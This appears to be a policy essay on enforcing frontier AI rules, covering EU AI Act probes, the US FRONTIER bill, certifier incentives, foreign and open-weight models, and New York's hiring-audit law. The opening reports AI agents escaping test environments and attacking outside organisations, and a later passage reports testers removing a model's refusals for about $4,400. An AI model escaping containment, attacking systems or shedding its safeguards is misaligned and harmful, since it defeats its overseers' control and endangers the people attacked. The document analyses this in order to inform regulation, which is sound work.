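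The requests followed accidents over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Mentioning its most severe power in public can help a regulator get companies to take its milder requests seriously, as long as they believe it might use that power.

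The AI Office found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient, and by mid-October it had sent them questions about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked for more information. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

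On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesman said it had only requested information so far and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not yet fined anyone under these powers or ordered a model off the market.

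The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and both accidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a laboratory. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A court might have to decide which provision prevails.

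Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission is slow, but its record with online platforms suggests how long the later steps may take. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in two years. If the Commission takes as long with AI, it will often be punishing conduct involving models that are no longer sold, and it will have to rely mainly on the threat of ordered measures to secure compliance.

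### The FRONTIER bill

The United States has no comparable federal law. The closest bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, a company's duties would grow with its size.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
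| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also hire a licensed IVO, which must report at least every six months |

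For large developers, an auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. For very large ones, the IVO judges whether the framework is good enough, so a company can't pass simply by promising little. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the IVOs.

The IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that is vague and could be lenient. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If the IVO estimates the benefits at $50 billion, the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 4%, odds that many people would not accept. IVOs would also have great freedom in estimating the benefits of a model that nobody has used yet.

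When an IVO finds a weakness, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't bury it. The developer has fourteen days to say how it will fix the problem, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the plan. The government sees both the plan and the opinion, but up to this point the process relies on persuasion. If the IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

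The Secretary can then issue an emergency order that stops or restricts the model's development, sale or internal use, so a developer could not escape the order by keeping the model for its own staff. The Secretary can limit the order to particular uses or customers, which would reduce the harm to everyone else. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding.

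The maximum fine for ordinary violations is $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. This settles how to count violations, which the state laws leave unclear, and makes delay expensive. But the expected penalty still grows slowly for the developer in the example. With a 20% chance of detection, it would take 1,000 days of violation to reach $200 million. With a 50% chance, it would take 400 days. A single false statement might count as one violation on one day, with a maximum fine of $1 million.

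The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in $13.7 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it obey. The bill deals with this by making people who wilfully break an order liable to up to ten years in prison.

The bill also improves on the state laws in what companies must report. A theft of model parameters or a loss of control over a model counts as a serious incident even if it injures nobody. But the Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold and can't lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

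### Replacing the states' rules

FRONTIER would stop states from imposing their own requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy.

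State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal fines, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause theirs. This is a useful safeguard because all fifty could still enforce the law if a future administration declined to, but they could not order a model off the market themselves.

A single set of rules would spare companies some duplicated work, but there would be a delay before the new assessments began. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year after the first suitable IVO received its licence. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, IVO assessments might not be compulsory until the second half of 2028. Illinois's yearly audits are due to start earlier, at the beginning of 2028.

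As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed six sponsors, three from each party, and no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the next one. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. That may help a successor bill, but the new majority could also want different terms.

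### Who has to prove what

In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft to FRONTIER that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The two texts define the danger similarly, as a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Both allow the government to stop a model only if the risk is imminent, and both would require outside evaluators to report such a risk within 72 hours. They differ mainly in who has to convince whom before the model is taken off the market.

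| | FRONTIER | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government needs first | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A detailed case that persuades the court |
| Who must justify the order | The Secretary, at a hearing inside the department after the order | The department, in court before the order |
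| How far the court trusts officials | It overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful | It decides every question without deference to the department |
| Who assesses developers | IVOs with a federal licence, for the largest companies | Evaluators who register but need no licence |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make it very hard to block a dangerous model. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft would also prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects unlicensed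 evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim does consider the draft better than FRONTIER on security and on models that escape their developer's control.

The government cut off two of Anthropic's models in June without publishing its evidence, which gave the company reason to distrust officials with emergency powers. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft bill reflects that experience. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated ideas the company had already published and did not include everything it wanted in law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called "not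 precise enough".

FRONTIER gives developers less protection from a mistaken order than it may seem to. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days to decide. The Secretary can also pick the hearing officer. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A developer could lose its best model for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. If this cost customers $50 million a day, the total would be $2.25 billion.

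Under Anthropic's draft, the opposite mistake is more likely. If a model has a 1% chance each day of causing a $100 billion disaster, each day the court spends on the case has an expected cost of $1 billion. A judge could act within a day or two on clear evidence, but evidence about a model's abilities is rarely clear, and the developer will know much more about the model than the government's lawyers do.

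If a court could review FRONTIER's provisional orders within a week, with little deference, mistaken orders would end sooner and the Secretary could still stop a dangerous model at once. The bill's exclusivity clause would be worth keeping in any version. It makes this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could still try to avoid it by citing another reason, such as espionage.

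### Rewarding certifiers for what they find

An IVO under FRONTIER has to tell the government about its client's failures, so its own incentives matter. *Both Eyes Open* (Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, 2023) examines such incentives with a mathematical model of the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose. In the model, AI companies race to build a product and choose whether to take safety precautions. Private regulators choose whether to pay for better ways of detecting unsafe conduct. Over time, both groups copy the choices that have earned the most.

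Bova and colleagues find that paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch can easily fail, because companies learn to adjust their conduct to the regulator they have. Companies behave well under a strict regulator, so it catches no violations and earns no bounties, while a lax regulator earns one whenever it happens to notice the risks its companies take. Regulators then have little reason to invest in better methods.

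The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", which means paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds that they missed a violation they should have caught.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better detection tools cost a certifier $2 million a year. A strict certifier buys them, and its client behaves safely. A lax certifier goes without them, and its client breaks the rules, which the certifier catches 20% of the time. If the government pays a $5 million bounty for catching a violation, the strict certifier loses $2 million because it has no violation to report, while the lax one earns $1 million on average. If the government instead pays each certifier $5 million a year and withholds the money for missed violations, the strict certifier earns $3 million after paying for its tools. The lax one still averages only $1 million, provided the government discovers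 every miss.

The scheme depends on the government discovering enough of the violations that certifiers miss. If it discovers only half of them, the lax certifier also earns $3 million on average, and if it discovers fewer, the lax certifier earns more. So the government still needs a way to check certifiers' work, such as the repeated readings in Gujarat. The model is theoretical and can't show how real certifiers would respond. But its argument against bounties is convincing, because a certifier that deters its clients from breaking the rules should not lose money as a result.

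FRONTIER applies a similar idea to licences. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be insufficiently safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to find and report flaws. The bill weakens this incentive by protecting licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless IVO would lose its licence but pay no damages. The protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to become an IVO.

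### Certificates for defence contractors

The US Defense Department already combines certificates, penalties and exclusion in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The scheme protects sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, that contractors keep on their own computers. Contractors have had to secure such information for years, but they used to assess their own compliance.

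The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows why that was not enough. In January 2021 it reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its true score was −142. It didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started.

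CMMC has three levels. At the lowest level, a company checks itself against 15 basic requirements every year. The middle level has 110 requirements, and most companies that need it must get a certificate from an accredited private certifier every three years. At the highest level, which covers the most sensitive projects, government assessors check the company. FRONTIER instead sends private certifiers to the largest and most dangerous developers. A government could assess these developers itself if it could hire the staff, because there are few of them.

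A company that falls short of the middle level can get a conditional certificate if it meets at least 80% of the requirements, including the most important ones. It then has 180 days to meet the rest before the certificate expires. This adds a step between a pass and exclusion, and gives a company close to the standard a strong reason to finish the work.

A senior company official must confirm every year that the company still meets the requirements. If the company knowingly lies to get or keep a contract, the False Claims Act, an older law, can make it pay three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim. A whistleblower who brings a successful case usually gets 15% to 30% of the money. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. Rewards this large can make detection more likely without more inspectors, but none of the state laws on frontier AI offers them.

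A company without the required certificate is not eligible for the contract, and main contractors must apply the same rule to their suppliers. Exclusion is automatic and doesn't depend on an official who might hesitate to impose it, so companies can be fairly sure that it will happen. In the formula above, this raises *s*, the chance that a detected violation leads to exclusion. The rule works because the government is the customer. It would put less pressure on a frontier developer that sells mostly to private companies, unless those companies also required the certificate.

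The department announced the scheme in 2019, simplified it in 2021 and only began putting it into contracts in November 2025. It scheduled the wider use of private certificates for 10 November 2026 and full application for November 2028. The department estimated that a middle-level certification would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years, not counting the security itself. Some companies with little defence work may decide it isn't worth the money, which would leave the department with fewer suppliers.

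Another problem is the shortage of certifiers. The department expected roughly 76,600 companies to need a private certificate, or about 25,500 assessments a year. In autumn 2025 it had fewer than 100 authorised certifiers. Even with 100, each would have to complete 255 assessments a year, about one every working day. The department can waive the certificate requirement for a particular purchase, and it will be tempted to do so whenever an important supplier is still waiting for an appointment.

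## Foreign developers and freely downloadable models

The Pentagon can make its suppliers get certificates because they want its contracts. A government has similar power over a foreign AI developer only if the developer wants something the government controls, usually access to customers. Some foreign developers can do without those customers, and some give their models away.

### When foreign companies comply

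When the EU passes a new rule, a company that sells worldwide decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a different version for other countries (Siegmann and Anderljung, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

Let *M* be the company's yearly profit in the EU before the rule, *C* the cost of complying, *D* the cost of keeping a second version, and *U* the profit it would lose elsewhere by selling the EU version there. The company stays if

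*M* > *C* + the smaller of *D* and *U*.

Suppose a developer earns $800 million a year in the EU and complying costs $100 million. Keeping a second version for other markets would cost $60 million, while selling the EU version everywhere would lose it $40 million. The developer would stay in the EU and sell the EU version everywhere. If the rule required a safeguard so unpopular that the loss rose to $300 million, the developer would keep two versions. If the loss stayed at $40 million but the developer earned only $120 million in the EU, it would leave, because staying would cost it at least $140 million.

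The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world the Brussels effect. Companies may apply the rules everywhere by choice, or foreign governments may copy them. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gives five conditions for a government to have this kind of influence:

1. It has a large consumer market that companies can't afford to ignore.
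2. Its regulators have the skill and power to enforce rules.
3. Its politicians are willing to write strict ones.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but investors can take their money to another country.
5. Companies would rather follow one standard everywhere than make different products for different countries.

The EU clearly meets the first condition for AI. Whether it meets the second is less certain, because the AI Office is small and the EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. Whether the fifth is met depends on the rule. A developer can't cheaply train a frontier model twice, so a rule about training or pre-release tests may protect people everywhere. But a developer can easily give users in different countries different filters and features. Outside the EU, its rules may therefore influence how companies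 build their models more than how the finished products behave.

The AI Act applies to some companies with no customers in the EU, if people there use what their systems produce. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, also describes less direct pressure from European customers, who may write audit clauses into contracts or ask for proof of good AI governance before they buy. A supplier in Nairobi might have to comply to keep a client, even if no regulator could fine it.

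Regulators have much less influence over a company that has no assets in the EU and doesn't care about European clients, because even a large fine is no deterrent if nobody can collect it. Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it more than €95 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that EU law applies to it, and had apparently paid nothing by late 2025.

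### AI products withheld from Europe

Companies can also hold back one product instead of leaving the market entirely. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, it left out the EU. Google launched Bard there two months later, after answering questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts. It introduced a limited version in March 2025.

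In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no launch date. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, notes that Apple had held back its AI features there once before. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the Commission's reading of the law would give other companies' assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. Apple also said it had proposed an 18-month plan to introduce the product gradually. The Commission replied that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, and that nothing in the law prevented it from launching new products. Apple's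 *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* adds that Europeans would still get Siri AI on Macs and on Apple's headset.

These disputes were about privacy and competition, so they don't show that a developer would keep a frontier model out of Europe to avoid the AI Act's safety duties. In two of the three, the product reached Europe within a year. Companies may also exaggerate the legal obstacles, because customers who can't get a product might blame the regulator. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argues that if EU rules lose their influence abroad, it will be because lawmakers became too confident of that influence and wrote poor laws.

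Keeping a product out of the EU achieves the regulator's aim for some harms. For example, a biased recruitment tool will not reject European applicants if no European employer can buy it. But criminals in Brazil can use a model to help them break into the computers of a hospital in Belgium, so keeping that model out of the EU protects Europeans very little.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

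The hospital in Belgium would be safer if Brazil regulated AI too. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to put pressure on countries that don't. Their plan covers all AI except what governments build for military and similar purposes. It has five steps:

1. **Standards.** Governments agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
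2. **National regulation.** Each country puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. A small country without the necessary experts can ask the new organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
3. **Certification.** The organisation checks each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are adequate. It doesn't certify companies or models.
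4. **Import limits.** Members refuse goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.
5. **Export limits.** Members can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs.

Frontier developers would have reason to prefer examination by their own governments to international inspections, because foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn their secrets.

Trade bans are usually hard to maintain because each country would like the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If France kept importing from an uncertified country, it would risk its own certificate, so each member would find it easiest to enforce the ban. They acknowledge the danger that if one large market left, others might follow.

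### Tracing AI through a supply chain

An importer can't always tell whether a product was made with AI from an uncertified country. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. If programmers used Cursor to write a car's brake software, a customs officer inspecting the car would find no trace of Moonshot's model.

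Members could require suppliers to declare which AI they used. The Forest Stewardship Council has a similar system for wood, which keeps the council's label only if it is traded between certified companies. But a complex product has many suppliers. If a car has 20 suppliers and each has a 95% chance of making an accurate declaration, the chance that all 20 declarations are accurate is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

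The import limits would be much easier to enforce if they covered only direct access to AI models and services, because a government can find out which country's developer is selling subscriptions to its citizens. This narrower ban would not cover a car whose designers used a foreign model, but using the model may not make the car any more dangerous.

### Agreement, trade losses and trade law

The proposal also depends on governments agreeing about what to require. Aviation is a hopeful precedent, since 52 governments negotiated the treaty behind today's international safety standards in about a month in 1944. But Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers have more conflicting interests in AI than in aviation, and that some may hope to use inspections to study their rivals' technology. They suggest starting with a small group of countries if necessary. A small group would agree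 more easily, but it would put less pressure on countries outside it, especially if China were one of them.

Members would lose a lot by enforcing the full import ban against China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how cheap open models are spreading through Chinese factories, logistics and robotics. The United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024. If only a quarter had come from factories that used Chinese AI, a strict ban would have cut off $110 billion of trade, including furniture and toys that pose no AI risk. Few governments would accept that loss, and China would know it. A ban on Chinese AI services alone is a more believable threat because it would cost members far less.

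Trager and colleagues think the trade limits could comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) law. WTO treaties let countries restrict trade to protect life, health and essential security, provided the measures don't discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel might ask how important the goal is, how much a ban contributes to it, how severely the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. A ban on furniture would probably fail because it would contribute so little to safety. A ban on a dangerous model would have a better chance, although China could point out that people can still download similar models.

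The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, and defended the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges objected to how the United States applied the ban, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and turned away shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country. The judges accepted a more flexible version in 2001. An AI scheme would be easier to defend under WTO rules if it also accepted different regulations that worked equally well. In practice those rules may matter less now, because the appeal court has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

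### Similar pressure in other industries

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. It required members to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from those countries. Twenty-four countries signed at the start, and by 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined. They have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

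The trade limits probably persuaded some countries, such as South Korea, which depended on exports. But chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and in 1990 members set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Detecting whether AI helped to design a product is at least as difficult.

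The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of the worst. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that being placed on the grey list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Some earlier research found no clear effect, and a country's weak institutions might deter investors even without a listing.

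The Financial Action Task Force's lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering seem to make governments change their laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also warn that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has decreased. Iran and North Korea have spent most of the past fifteen years on the black list, so the pressure works poorly on governments that are already isolated.

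The US rating system for foreign aviation regulators is closest to the proposal for AI, because it rates countries, not airlines. If the FAA finds that a country's regulator falls short of international standards, that country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, days after the Indian cabinet had approved 75 more inspectors, and restored its rating 14 months later. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and got it back in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Because existing flights continue, American passengers lose little, so the FAA can downgrade even an important neighbour such as Mexico.

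The United States also used its stock markets to get access to Chinese audits. For more than a decade, China had prevented American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove a company from US exchanges if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut that period to two years. More than 160 companies were at risk. In August 2022 China agreed to allow inspections, and the inspectors went to Hong Kong that autumn. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined at the first two firms.

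Two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A deadline can therefore open most companies to inspection while some of the most politically sensitive ones leave. In AI, the companies that leave might be the ones a regulator most wants to inspect.

Trager and colleagues also cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties linked to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims. But officials in these four cases could identify what they were excluding, whether it was a tank of gas, a bank transfer, an aircraft or a listed share. They could similarly identify AI chips and paid AI services, but not AI hidden in a supply chain.

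### Models that anyone can download

The threat of exclusion has the least effect on a developer that releases an open-weight model. Anyone can copy the trained parameters and run them without an account, a contract or any further involvement from the developer. If a certifier discovers a dangerous flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers.

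The AI Act normally requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. It exempts developers that release their models under a free and open licence, unless a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risks. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw such a model, and a company that wanted to sell other products in Europe might obey, but this would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

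Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself, at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model as released refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, but Bot Mutiny reports that testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A certificate for an open-weight model therefore means little unless the certifier has also tested the model with its safeguards removed.

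Zhipu built that model despite being on the US government's Entity List, which means American companies generally need a licence to export to it. The export limits may have slowed Zhipu down, but they did not stop it from building a model with dangerous abilities. Federal investigators also found that major Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their capabilities, a method that requires no smuggled chips.

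### American companies that use Chinese models

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and researchers. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading online collection of open models over the preceding year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since engineers may try models without adopting them. However, the three companies do rely on some of the Chinese models they downloaded.

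Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise 250,000 support cases and calls. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. A regulator therefore couldn't find these models by looking at sales. The models run on American servers, which greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will go to China.

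The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, compare the situation to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Small American phone companies bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

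DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company had put 25 families of Chinese models into significant use. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months. But it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately, faster than anyone could replace a phone mast. Finding hidden models may therefore be a bigger problem than replacing known ones.

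Much of the report is about dependence on China, which is a different problem from unsafe AI. An American open-weight model with the same hacking abilities and removable safeguards would be equally useful to criminals. A model's origin may still matter for some uses, because a developer can train a model to misbehave in rare situations that ordinary tests miss. Researchers have found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics. A certifier who didn't include such topics in its tests would pass these models.

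### What regulators can still control

When there is no seller to fine, a regulator can turn to the companies that store, run or use the model. Websites that host models could remove a dangerous one. This would keep many casual users from getting it, though copies would soon appear on foreign sites and file-sharing networks.

Companies that rent out computing power have more control over the largest models. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, before counting the memory for users' requests. Most people would have to rent those chips. A government could require the companies that rent them out to check large customers and refuse to run certain models, much as Trager and colleagues propose for data centres. But smaller models need far less hardware, and some run on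 a laptop. A criminal could also rent the chips abroad.

Regulators can penalize businesses that use open-weight models more easily than the foreign developers that release them. DoorDash, for example, has offices, customers and money, so a government can fine it even if it can't fine the Chinese developer of a model the company uses. The EU's AI Act already makes the provider of a high-risk product responsible for any open-weight model inside it, much as OSHA holds employers responsible for uncertified equipment.

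To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to know which models are inside a product. The House report recommends a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If Anysphere had been required to provide one, its customers would have known about Moonshot from the start. Companies could still lie on these lists, but American companies that did so would risk the penalties for fraud.

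The report also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep federal agencies from buying or using them, as MeriTalk reported. Bars on public contracts are fairly easy to enforce, and companies without such contracts can still use the models they want. For infrastructure, a government could also test open-weight models from every country, so that an unsafe model would not be allowed just because it is American.

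A ban on all business use would be much harder to justify. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to adapt. Companies can also keep confidential data on their own servers, and a model they have downloaded keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt or a government cuts off access, as happened to users of Fable 5. Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model far more closely than one they can reach only through a developer's website. Experts quoted in the Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) warned that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the warning is plausible because the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison that the House committees used.

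Another bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill could reduce dependence on China without forcing anyone to switch. It would not reduce misuse, and might increase it if the new American models were as capable and as easy to alter as the best Chinese ones.

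Restrictions on businesses also do little to stop criminals, who won't comply with requirements such as a bill of materials. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule against using DeepSeek at work would not have protected the banks. The best time to prevent such harms is before a developer publishes a model's parameters, and only a government with power over the developer can require tests then. For Zhipu, that government is China's. Other governments can offer China something in return for requiring the tests, such as access to chips or to their markets.

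If China doesn't agree, other governments can still prepare for the release. The House report notes that Zhipu's model reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview only five months after that model had seemed too dangerous for general release. Restricting the American model therefore gave defenders about five months' warning. A government could use such a delay to give banks, hospitals and software companies early access to the restricted model, so they can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equivalent.

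## Checking whether enforcement works

After a government licenses certifiers, sets fines and takes the power to exclude products from the market, it still has to find out whether companies comply and whether the rules make anyone safer. New York City was the first government to require bias audits of commercial AI hiring tools, but more than three years after enforcement began, nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination.

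### Local Law 144

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer can use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law was due to start in January 2023, but the city took until July to write the detailed rules and begin enforcement.

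The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. In the city's example, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so the audit is a form of disclosure rather than certification. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply with this law, though it might be breaking others.

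The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the weight it gives a tool's scores can be the only difference between an employer that needs an audit and one that doesn't.

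### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as if they were applying for jobs. They did this in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

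The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Some reports were hard to find, and the researchers learned of two only when they wrote to the employers.

Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York, and 14 of those had published an audit. The compliance rate would be 100% if the law covered only those 14, but 7% if it covered 200. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

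Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not cover them. They may have used no hiring tools, or given a tool's score less weight than an interview. If this explains most of the missing audits, larger fines won't produce many more, and the city would have to widen the law's definition.

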